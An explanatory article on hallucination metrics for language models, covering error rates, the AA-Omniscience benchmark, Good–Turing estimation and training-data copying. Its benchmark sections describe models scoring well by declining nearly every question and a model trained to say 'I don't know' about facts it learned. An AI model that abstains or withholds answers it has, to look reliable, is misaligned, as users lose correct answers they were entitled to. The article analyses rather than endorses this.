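# Why error rate alone misleads when judging generative models

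## Error rate and two models that never err

A generative model is a computer system that learns from a large collection of texts or images and then produces new ones. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on generative models of text, called language models. These models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, so people often compare them by error rate, the share of a model's output that is wrong. Other things being equal, a low error rate is desirable. But a model that says "I don't know" every time has an error rate of zero, and so does one that only repeats texts from its training data, though hardly anyone would want either.

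### What the error rate measures

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Every possible text has some probability, the probabilities add up to one, and the model writes by drawing a text at random according to them. In practice, a chatbot picks one word (or fragment of a word) after another, each with a probability that depends on the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Below, q is the model's distribution and p is the true distribution, from which the training texts came.

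Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider only plausible texts and divide them into two classes that do not overlap: valid texts, V, and errors, E. The error rate is the total probability that the model gives to errors:

q(E) = the sum of q(x) over all texts x in E.

The error rate, q(E), is the probability that a text drawn from the model is an error. If q(E) = 0.05, one output in twenty is wrong on average. Kalai and colleagues exclude gibberish because current models seldom produce it, but they note that their main theorem still holds if gibberish counts as error.

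E can include errors as different as a misspelled greeting, a wrong count of the letters in a word, and a wrong birthday. A hallucination is one kind of error, a plausible falsehood stated as fact. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

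DeepSeek-V3 could instead have abstained by saying "I don't know" or asking for more context. An abstention is neither a right answer nor a false statement, but Kalai and colleagues use only two classes, so they had to put it in one of them and chose V.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, explains that these texts carry no labels for true and false. The model gets only positive examples of fluent language and has to approximate the distribution behind them. Statisticians call this task density estimation, which means using samples from a distribution p to find a distribution q that is close to p. Pretraining produces a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant through further stages,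 together called post-training.

### Two ways to score zero

Kalai and colleagues set out to prove that base models produce errors even when their training data contain none. An immediate obstacle was that many language models never err. Examples include a model that always outputs "I don't know" and one that reproduces a randomly chosen training example. They observe that both models fail at density estimation, the basic goal of statistical language modelling.

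They also mention that a perfect model, with q = p, would make no errors but would need a prohibitive amount of training data. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version published in *Nature*, keeps the silent model and the perfect predictor as its two examples of models that produce no falsehoods. An error rate of zero therefore does not show whether a model is the best possible or has learned nothing.

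The observation rests on two assumptions. The first is that "I don't know" is not an error. Many exams are scored differently, with a blank answer getting the same zero as a wrong one, so the silent model would fail every question. The second is that the training text contains no errors, or p(E) = 0. Real collections of text contain errors. If 3% of the training texts were false, a model that copied them at random would produce falsehoods 3% of the time.

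Kalai and colleagues assume clean training data because it makes their result stronger. If a model errs after training on perfect data, it should err at least as much after training on flawed data. The copying model's perfect record depends entirely on this assumption, whereas the silent model would make no errors whatever the training data contained.

Both models score zero because the error rate depends only on the probability that lies outside V. Any distribution confined to V gets the same score, whether it covers all of V, half of V or a single sentence. A developer could even remove most of the valid sentences a model can produce and move their probability to one safe sentence without raising the error rate.

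Recent theory therefore measures hallucination and breadth separately. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) define the hallucination rate as the probability that an output is not a valid string, and breadth as the share of valid strings that the model can produce. They remark that memorising the training examples avoids hallucination but gives no breadth. A model that can emit every string has full breadth but no guarantee about hallucination.

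They also prove a result for the simple case where the true distribution is uniform over the valid strings and the model is uniform over some set of strings. The total variation distance between the two distributions (the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one set of strings) then equals the hallucination rate or the missing breadth, whichever is larger. A model that covers 1% of the valid strings and nothing else has a hallucination rate of 0 but a distance of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

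Forbidding copies rules out one narrow model but still allows others. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) studies a setting with this rule. An adversary reveals the strings of an unknown language one at a time, in any order. The generator must answer each time with a string that neither side has produced before, and after some finite time all its strings must belong to the language. Earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed that a generator can achieve this for any countable list of infinite languages, but their guarantee doesn't cover how much of the language the generator produces. Their algorithm avoids errors by limiting itself to more and more restrictive sets of strings, which may confine it to a very narrow part of the language.

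Copying is also less odd than it may seem, because under some conditions never outputting anything new is the only sure way to avoid hallucination entirely. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Their framework makes no special provision for abstention. Under these conditions, any model that gives some probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate at least some of the time. The second assumption is strong. It suits birthdays, which follow no pattern, but not arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and apply it to new sums.

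### A small world of birthdays

We can compute all this exactly in a small invented world of 100 people, each with one of 365 possible birthdays. A text is either "I don't know" or a sentence that states a birthday for one person, so there are 36,501 plausible texts. Of these, 101 are valid: the 100 true birthdays and "I don't know". The other 36,400 are errors, because each person has 364 wrong dates.

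In the true distribution, "I don't know" appears 10% of the time and each of the 100 true birthdays appears 0.9% of the time. The training data contain "I don't know" and 80 of the birthdays, but nothing about the other 20 people. A new text from the true distribution therefore has a 20 × 0.9% = 18% chance of being absent from the training data. Kalai and Vempala call this probability the missing mass.

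Such a gap can arise by ordinary chance. A random sample of about 180 texts would, on average, leave about 20 of the 100 birthdays unmentioned. A real sample of that size would also mention some people more often than others. For simplicity, the example leaves out this unevenness, so the texts that do appear keep their true proportions to one another.

Three models learn from these data:

- **The abstainer** outputs "I don't know" with probability 1.
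- **The copier** outputs a randomly chosen training text. It can produce "I don't know" and the 80 birthdays in the data, and their probabilities grow a little to fill the space that the absent 20 leave.
- **The fitted model** gives "I don't know" and the 80 birthdays their true probabilities, 82% in total. It spreads the remaining 18% evenly over the 20 absent people and all 365 dates for each, which makes 7,300 sentences. Because everybody has only one birthday, it gives no probability to other dates for the 80 people in the data.

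| | "I don't know" | Each of the 80 birthdays in the data | Each of the 20 absent true birthdays | Valid texts it can produce | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 10% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 101 | 0 |
| Abstainer | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier | 12.2% | 1.1% | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Fitted model | 10% | 0.9% | 0.0025% | 101 | 17.95% |

The fitted model generates statements about the 20 absent people 18% of the time. For each of them, 364 of the 365 dates are wrong, so nearly all of this missing mass becomes error, and the model's error rate is q(E) = 0.18 × 364/365, or about 18%.

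By error rate, the abstainer and the copier tie for first place and the fitted model comes last. Yet the fitted model has made the most of its data. It reproduces the true probabilities of everything it has seen and reserves the right amount of probability for what it has not. It errs on the 20 absent birthdays because nothing in the training data indicates which dates are correct. The copier avoids these errors by treating those 20 birthdays as impossible, and the abstainer by treating all 100 that way. Cross-entropy, the measure of fit that pretraining minimises, ranks the fitted model first. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that a model that fits its data well must err on facts of this kind.

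### Failure for a base model and for an assistant

The fitted model is still unpleasant to use, because nearly one in five of its statements is false and a reader cannot tell which. Whether it is a good model depends on what it is used for.

A base model is meant to match a distribution. Kalai and Vempala point out that any language model can either predict text or generate it, but the two uses require different qualities. They give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", along with other likely words such as "salad". But if a model made up sentences about people's lunches and presented them as fact, almost all of them would be false. The same is true of the fitted model's even spread over 365 dates. It is a sound forecast of what a text about an unknown person might contain,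 but any single date drawn from it would be a poor one to state as fact. Unlike the abstainer and the copier, the fitted model forecasts text well.

An assistant has to be useful. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, sets the goal of models that are "useful, safe, and aligned" with people's needs. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) includes the goal of an assistant that is "exceptionally helpful" as well as honest. Neither aim includes closely matching the distribution of training text, and doing so may hinder them. Kalai and colleagues write that a well-aligned model should not hallucinate, so its probabilities should be expected to fit ordinary text poorly.

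A model can be a bad density estimator and still be a decent, if limited, assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe one that is easy to build from a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it responds "I don't know" to anything it can't answer. It never hallucinates, but it models language very badly because it assigns zero probability to nearly everything people write. Its error rate is zero, the same as that of a model that always abstains, even though it answers some questions.

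The copier never errs, but it isn't useful for answering questions. Its eighty true birthdays are worth having, but it picks its text at random, so a person who asks about one birthday will most likely receive another. To become useful, it would have to match its stored texts to the questions, as the database does.

Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's guidance for factual questions ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how many points a wrong answer should lose, but it is enough to show where the abstainer fails as an assistant. "I don't know" is a sensible reply for the 20 people missing from the training data, since a guess would be wrong 364 times out of 365. For the other 80, the answer was in the data, and the abstainer withholds it.

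## The model that always says "I don't know"

A quiz makes it easy to measure how badly a model does if it always says "I don't know". Every question has a known answer, so a tester can count how many the model gets right, gets wrong and doesn't answer. But testers calculate the error rate differently, dividing the number of wrong answers by one of three totals.

Suppose a model answers c questions correctly, p partly correctly and i incorrectly, and abstains on a. A tester can report its wrong answers as a share of:

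- all questions, i/(c + p + i + a), which is the error rate in the sense used so far;
- attempted questions, i/(c + p + i), which gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has chosen to give one;
- questions not answered correctly, i/(p + i + a), which shows how often the model states something false when it doesn't give the right answer.

A model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer, so its error rate is 0 whether we divide its wrong answers by all questions or only by the questions it didn't answer correctly. If we divide by the questions it attempted, the rate is 0/0, which is undefined.

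In the invented world, a tester could ask for each of the 100 birthdays once. The fitted model has learned 80 of them. If it must answer every question, it guesses the other 20 dates and gets nearly all wrong, but it can decline those questions if it is allowed to abstain.

| | Correct | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempts | Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
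| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Fitted model, always answering | 80% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Fitted model, declining the 20 absent people | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The same 20 mistakes give an error rate of 20% or 100%, depending on the denominator. The rate is 100% when the denominator is the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, because a model that never abstains gets all of those wrong. If the model declined those 20 questions instead, all three rates would fall to 0.

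### A benchmark that rewards abstaining

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drafted the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. The questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, and each has one short, exact answer, such as a name, date or number.

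The model has to answer without web search or other tools. Its instructions are to be clear when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then grades the reply. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source as not attempted.

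Jackson and colleagues calculate two scores from these grades, besides plain accuracy:

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

On the index, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and an abstention or a partly correct answer changes nothing. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. It did not correctly answer 84% of the questions, and it gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22% of all questions. Ignoring partly correct answers, about 58% of its attempts were therefore wrong. Anyone who read the 26% as the chance that one of Haiku's answers is false would trust the model far too much.

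The hallucination rate is still informative when two models have similar accuracy. Both then fail to answer a similar number of questions correctly, and the rate shows which model guesses more on those questions. Jackson and colleagues use it this way when they call Haiku more reliable than gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with similar accuracy. They also found that larger models knew more but didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates.

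Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above 0 on the index. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. The researchers acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and so take fourth place, but they say such behaviour is rare in practice. The lowest attempt rate they saw was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%.

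They also suggest that a future version could take off half a point for a wrong answer. The abstainer would still score 0, but Haiku would rise from about −6 to about 5 and overtake it.

### Near-total silence in 2026

The reply about attempt rates has not held up. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, at 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is a small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

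MiniCPM5-1B scored −1 on the index and declined "the vast majority" of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Its hallucination rate of 1% means that it gave wrong answers to about 1% of the questions, and its index of −1 means that its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones by about 1% of the questions. Even with the most generous rounding, its accuracy was therefore no more than about 1%. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it attempted at most two or three questions in every hundred, and more of those answers were wrong than right.

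Artificial Analysis reported MiniCPM5-1B's −1 as the best score for a model of its size and called abstaining "the more honest posture". Comparable models scored between −70 and −89. But a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored 0, higher than all of these models.

The hallucination rate misled at least one reader. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user asked why MiniCPM5-1B was beating the leading models and called it "almost the ideal" knowledge-retrieval engine. OpenBMB replied that a small model can get a low hallucination rate by frequently refusing to answer, and that the rate needs to be read together with accuracy and answer rate. For that reason, the lab had not advertised the result. Nothing in the exchange suggests that OpenBMB tried to game the test.

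A larger model from the same lab, MiniCPM5-2B, is less extreme. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% right and scored −12. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B got twice as many right but scored −53, because it attempted far more questions and got many more wrong. Both MiniCPM5 models had attempt rates below 42%, the lowest that Jackson and colleagues gave.

A model that always says "I don't know" scores 0 on the index. That was enough for fourth place in 2025, because the questions were so hard that nearly every model got more wrong than right. By the summer of 2026, the best models scored above 40 on the original questions, far above the 0 that such a model gets.

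### Accurate models with high hallucination rates

The same denominator can make a very knowledgeable model look bad. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest it had measured until then, and a hallucination rate of 72.6%. The model attempted 93.4% of the questions. The hallucination rate covers only the 32.8% of questions it didn't answer correctly, and 72.6% of 32.8% is about 24%, so roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong.

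The table compares these models on the original questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published figures, and partly correct answers are not counted as attempts.

| | Accuracy | Wrong, out of all questions | Wrong, out of attempts | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | at most about 1% | about 1% | more than half | 1% | −1 |
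| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 72% | 22% | −12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 26% | 73% | 43 |

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest hallucination rate of the four real models, but its answers are the most likely to be right by a wide margin. Its rate covers only the third of the questions that it could not answer correctly. These are presumably the hardest for it, and it attempted most of them anyway. For MiniCPM5-1B, the rate covers practically the whole test, so the two rates describe behaviour on very different sets of questions.

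A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 50 questions out of 100 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. It answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right, so its hallucination rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 10. Its rate is now 10/20, or 50%. The model is more useful and makes no new mistakes, but its rate rises because there are fewer questions in the denominator.

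Something similar accounts for part of the change between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, and wrong answers rose by about as much, from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions, so the index hardly moved. But the hallucination rate rose nine points, from 63.6% to 72.6%. If wrong answers had stayed at 22.0%, the smaller denominator alone would have raised the rate by about three and a half points. The additional wrong answers account for the rest.

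Descriptions of the hallucination rate can also be wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported an 88% hallucination rate for Google's model and defined it as the share of false responses "among all incorrect attempts". Read literally, that definition would give 100% for any model that ever made a mistake. The denominator also has to include the questions the model declined to answer.

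In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced v1.1 of the test, with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the new name for the index) of 67. The difference between the two figures means that it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Since it did not answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 57%.

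Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates on v1.1, at 4% each, followed by the much smaller LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's 4% is for its medium reasoning setting. At its high setting, it ranked first on AA-Omniscience at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). So a low rate doesn't always mean that a model declined to answer almost every question, but the rate alone can't show whether it did. MiniCPM5-1B is no longer among the lowest, probably because Artificial Analysis has not run it on the new questions. The company's *MiniCPM5-1B vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* shows no score for it on the overall index that includes v1.1.

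That overall index, the Intelligence Index, combines nine tests on a scale of 100. It weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate at 5%. The abstainer would get all five points for the hallucination rate, which is generous for a model that has answered nothing, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 gets about two. Claude Fable 5.2 still comes out well ahead on the two parts together, with about ten points to the abstainer's five, because accuracy has the larger weight.

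### When silence is the better answer

Artificial Analysis has good reasons for rewarding abstention in its test. The announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that models should never make up facts, even though an attempt that might fail can be useful in other tasks, such as writing code. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for an unfamiliar fact usually can't tell whether the answer is true without looking it up, which they hoped to avoid.

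An "I don't know" can also lead to a right answer if it prompts a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Haiku, which have relatively little knowledge but often abstain when they lack the answer, may be well suited to use with search tools.

Even the abstainer's fourth place makes some sense. The abstainer would have served a user better than most of the models in the 2025 test, including Haiku, if that user believed every answer, gained as much from a right answer as they lost from a wrong one, and asked only questions as hard as these. Its advantage would be larger if a wrong answer did more harm than a right one did good, as it might with the dose of a medicine.

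Whether abstaining helps depends on the answers the model would have given, and the error rate doesn't measure those. MiniCPM5-1B probably withheld few correct answers. Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model of similar size that guesses freely, scored −89. Right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100%, so that model got at most 5.5% of the questions right. If MiniCPM5-1B could answer about as many correctly, answering everything would have added a few correct answers and far more wrong ones.

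If Claude Fable 5.2 declined every question, its hallucination rate would drop from about 57% to 0. That would look like a great improvement, but users would lose the correct answers it now gives to 79% of the questions. How much usefulness a model loses by declining also depends on how difficult the questions are. A small model loses little by declining a question about an obscure legal case, but it would be useless to someone who wanted to know the capital of France if it declined that question too.

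A tester could estimate the loss by asking the same questions twice, first with permission to abstain and then without. Apart from lucky guesses, correct answers that appear only in the second round are ones the model withheld in the first. Lucky guesses would be common on a multiple-choice test but rare on questions about birthdays, which have 365 possible answers. Measures of selective answering go further and track how errors increase as a model answers more questions.

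### Whether "I don't know" can be false

Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid text. Taken literally, though, it is a claim about the speaker that could be false.

Consider two models that always answer "I don't know." One is a single line of code. The other learned the 80 birthdays before its developer trained it to decline every question. Their outputs are identical, so both have an error rate of zero. But when the question is about one of those birthdays, "I don't know" is true of the line of code and arguably false of the trained model. If false abstentions counted as errors, the trained model's error rate on the 100-question quiz would be 80%.

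Dividing texts into valid ones and errors can't capture this difference, because the same sentence gets the same label whichever model produced it. To count false abstentions, a tester would also need to find out what each model knows.

Whether a model knows an answer is hard to settle, because knowledge comes in degrees. A model might give the right answer every time when pressed, or only one time in three. The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience include a case in between. The question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment, a puzzle in the theory of knowledge, and the reference answer is Carl Ginet. In the sample reply, the model is not aware of who proposed it but suggests it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Jackson and colleagues tell the grader to mark this as not attempted, because the reply states a lack of knowledge.

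The decision is defensible, since narrowing the answer to two names is not the same as knowing which is right. But a reply with two names, one of them correct, then gets the same score as "I don't know". A user with access to a library would find the two names much more helpful.

Whether the reply is false also depends on its wording. "I'm not certain" may be true where "I don't know" would be false, and "no answer" makes no claim about knowledge. The developer of the trained model could therefore remove any falsehood by changing its one sentence to "no answer". People who asked for the 80 birthdays would still not get them. Withholding an answer is therefore a separate fault from stating a falsehood, and a stricter definition of error would not be enough to detect it.

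## The model that copies its training text

Unlike a model that always abstains, one that copies its training text provides everything it could have learned from that text. It falls short only when a new text would differ from every text in the training data. How much it misses therefore depends on how often that happens, which a simple count can estimate.

### What the copier leaves out

Statisticians call the copier's distribution the empirical distribution. If a text x appears k times among n training texts, the copier gives it the probability

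q(x) = k/n.

No model fits the training data better than one that copies it. Suppose the data consist of three texts, A, A and B. The copier gives A a probability of 2/3 and B a probability of 1/3, so the chance of drawing the three texts in that order is 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.148. If a model gave A and B a probability of 1/2 each, the chance would be 0.125. Giving any probability to a text outside the data would also lower the product, because it would leave less for A and B.

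The copier does as badly as a model can on new data. It assigns a probability of zero to any text that never appeared in training (k = 0), so a single such text makes the probability of a whole new batch zero. Statisticians therefore usually judge fit on held-out text, which is real text they kept out of training.

The missing mass, the chance that a new text is absent from the training data, can be written as

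p(U) = the sum of p(x) over all texts x in U,

where U is the set of absent texts. The birthday world's 18% comes straight from its invented true distribution. For real text, nobody knows the true distribution, and it may seem that a collection of texts can reveal nothing about the texts it lacks.

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good found a way to estimate the missing mass while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of observations that appear exactly once. Suppose a training set has ten texts, each stating one person's birthday. Three are about Ada, two about Ben, two about Carla, and one each about Dan, Eve and Femi. Dan, Eve and Femi each appear once, so the estimate is 3/10, or 30%.

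This works because each text can be treated like a fresh draw made after the other nine. If we remove a text about Ada, the other nine still contain a copy of it, but if we remove the one about Dan, they don't. Three of the ten texts appear only once, so the removed text is new to the rest in three of ten cases. The chance that a fresh draw is new is therefore estimated at 30%.

The algebra confirms it. A text with true probability p(x) appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p(x) × (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all texts and dividing by n gives the expected share of texts that appear once:

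the sum of p(x) × (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹ over all texts x.

Since (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that x is absent from n − 1 draws, this sum is also the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. One more draw lowers it by at most 1/n, which hardly matters for large n.

In the birthday world, a random sample of 180 texts contains, on average, 32 people whose birthday appears exactly once. The estimate is then 32/180, or 17.8%, and the true missing mass averages 17.7%. Kalai and Vempala cite results showing that, for any distribution, the estimate from n texts is very likely to be within roughly 1/√n of the truth, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten texts that margin is about 30 percentage points, so the example with Ada shows the method but gives a poor estimate. For a million texts it is about 0.1 percentage points.

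More data helps a model that copies its training text, though perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, a constant share of the distinct items appears only once, however large the collection grows. Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the fraction of training examples that are facts seen only once, and use it to bound the errors of models that fit their data well.

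### Why reading the samples does not reveal copying

Someone who judged the copier by reading its output would find nothing wrong. Every text is fluent because a person wrote it, and true if the training data are true. The texts are also as varied as the data. Readers trying to tell the copier's texts from real ones could do no better than chance.

Many automatic measures also miss copying, because they compare generated and real collections only in aggregate. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) demonstrated this in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, using a model whose copying they could adjust. Their data were points in a plane, arranged in two crescents. The model generated each new point by picking a training point at random and adding noise. It fitted the crescents well with the right amount of noise, but with almost none it copied its training points.

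The Fréchet distance, which underlies a popular score for generated images called FID, was practically the same for the well-fitted model and for every model that copied more. Precision and recall curves hardly changed either. These measures are good at detecting a model that leaves out whole regions of the data, but a model that copies its training set leaves out none of the regions that set covers.

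### A test with three samples

Meehan and colleagues' own test adds held-out items to the comparison. It needs the training set, a sample of real items that the model never saw, and a sample of generated items. It also needs a way to measure the distance between any two items. The test then has three steps:

1. For each held-out item, find the distance to the nearest training item.
2. Do the same for each generated item.
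3. Pair every generated item with every held-out item, and count the share of pairs in which the generated item is farther from the training set.

If the model has learned the true distribution, its items should be as far from the training set as fresh real items, so the share should be about one half. A share well below one half means the model is copying, while a share well above it means the model fits poorly and produces items unlike the real ones.

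Suppose four held-out items lie at distances 4, 5, 7 and 8 from the training set, and four generated items lie at 1, 2, 3 and 6. The generated item is farther away in only two of the 16 pairs (6 against 4, and 6 against 5), a share of 12.5%. That suggests copying, but eight items are too few to establish it.

Meehan and colleagues use the standard Mann–Whitney U test to judge whether such a gap could be chance. U is the number of pairs in which the generated item is farther. If m generated and n held-out items come from the same distribution, U averages mn/2 and has a standard deviation of √(mn(m + n + 1)/12). In the example, U is 2, which is less than two standard deviations below the average of 8. With 100 items of each kind and the same 12.5% share of pairs, U would be 1,250, more than nine standard deviations below the average of 5,000.

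In the birthday world, let the distance be 0 for a text in the training data and 1 for any other, and count a tie as half a pair. A fresh true text is in the training data 82% of the time. The copier's texts always are, so they are never farther away than the fresh text and tie with it in 82% of pairs, which gives a share of 41%. The fitted model's texts are in the training data 82% of the time, as often as fresh true texts are, so its share is 50%.

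The test doesn't measure truth, so the fitted model passes even though 18% of its output is false. The abstainer gets 41%, the same as the copier, because "I don't know" is itself a training text. To tell them apart, a tester would have to check how varied their output is. By this test, a model copies if it repeats training text more often than fresh real text would, so repetition is not a fault in itself.

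A model can also copy in one region and fit badly in another, so the two effects cancel out. Meehan and colleagues therefore group similar items into cells, run the test in each cell and average the results. One of their models of handwritten digits scored 8.5 standard deviations below the expected value in one cell and 3.3 above it in another. They also tested BigGAN, an image generator, on photographs of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. Its average score was below zero at almost every setting, although the generated and real photographs were roughly similar overall by FID.

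The test needs many held-out items. For the photographs there were only 50 per category, enough for just three cells. The test can also miss copying. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) points out that a model might copy in regions too irregular for the usual clustering methods to isolate, and offers an algorithm guaranteed to find copying if there are enough data.

### Near-copies and paraphrase

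The result of such a test depends on how it measures distance from the training text. If only exact matches count, a page copied with one comma changed looks new. Counting changed characters would catch that page but miss a paraphrase. "Ada was born on 3 May" shares few words with "Ada's birthday is 3 May", yet it adds no information. A model that reworded every training text would pass a test based on wording but still couldn't state a new fact.

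A distance based on meaning could catch the paraphrase, but it might also treat "Ada's birthday is 4 May" as a near-copy, even though that sentence is new and false. Changing one character in a birthday can turn a copy into an error.

Looser matching also picks up text that is merely predictable. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B, an open language model, nearly reproduced the original in 1.6% of cases when completing Python functions from its training data. A baseline model did so in 1.2% of cases. Only 0.5% of the functions counted as memorised, meaning that OLMo nearly reproduced them and the baseline model did not.

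Short matches have the same problem. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia passages that were in a model's training data with similar passages that were not. The model reproduced the last ten tokens (words or fragments of words) of 7.5% of the training passages. It reproduced the endings of the other passages about 24% as often, although it can't have memorised those. Nearly a quarter of the apparent copying was therefore predictable language. For the last 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.02%, so predictability explained very little of the copying.

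Like the three-sample test, their method uses unseen text as the baseline. To allow for near-copies, they first set a tolerance, the greatest difference at which two passages still count as the same. The unseen passages must have no match in the training data within that tolerance. Otherwise a passage could count as unseen even though the model was trained on a copy with slightly different punctuation.

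### How much language models copy

Language models reproduce some of their training text. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found licences, computer code and other often-repeated text in the output of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Chatbots also reproduced text in ordinary use. Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, gave chatbots everyday writing tasks. Depending on the model, between 7% and 15% of the resulting text belonged to stretches of at least 50 characters that also appeared on the web. Most of the stories and explanations that people wrote for the same prompts contained no such stretch.

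Fifty characters is less than a line of print, and many of those matches were stock phrases. Copying whole books is more serious. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. For each book, they measured how much of the text falls in 50-token passages that a model would continue word for word with at least a given probability.

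At a threshold of 1%, the passages covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They covered 25% for the older Llama 1 65B and 0.4% for Pythia 12B, another open model. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, was below 0.4% for every model. The training data for all three models included Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that contains both novels.

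An average would hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Cooper and colleagues also ran the measurement on books published after the Llama models' training ended. They found no memorised text except copyright notices and popular quotations, so chance can't explain the results for *Harry Potter*.

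How much a model copies also depends on its prompt. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) searched the complete training data of three open base models for matches with the models' outputs. When the models continued everyday sentences, 0.4% to 0.9% of outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text. With no prompt, the share ranged from 1.9% to 41.4%.

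OLMo 3 32B has the highest figure. Most of the long matches that Barmina and colleagues inspected for that model were coding exercises and code, and for the other models they were often licences, templates and formulaic notices. But 6.6% of the outputs that Comma, a smaller model, generated without a prompt contained a long passage that occurs only once in its training data. The search can't detect paraphrases, and Barmina and colleagues did not compare their matches with a baseline of unseen text. They also warn against applying the results to post-trained models.

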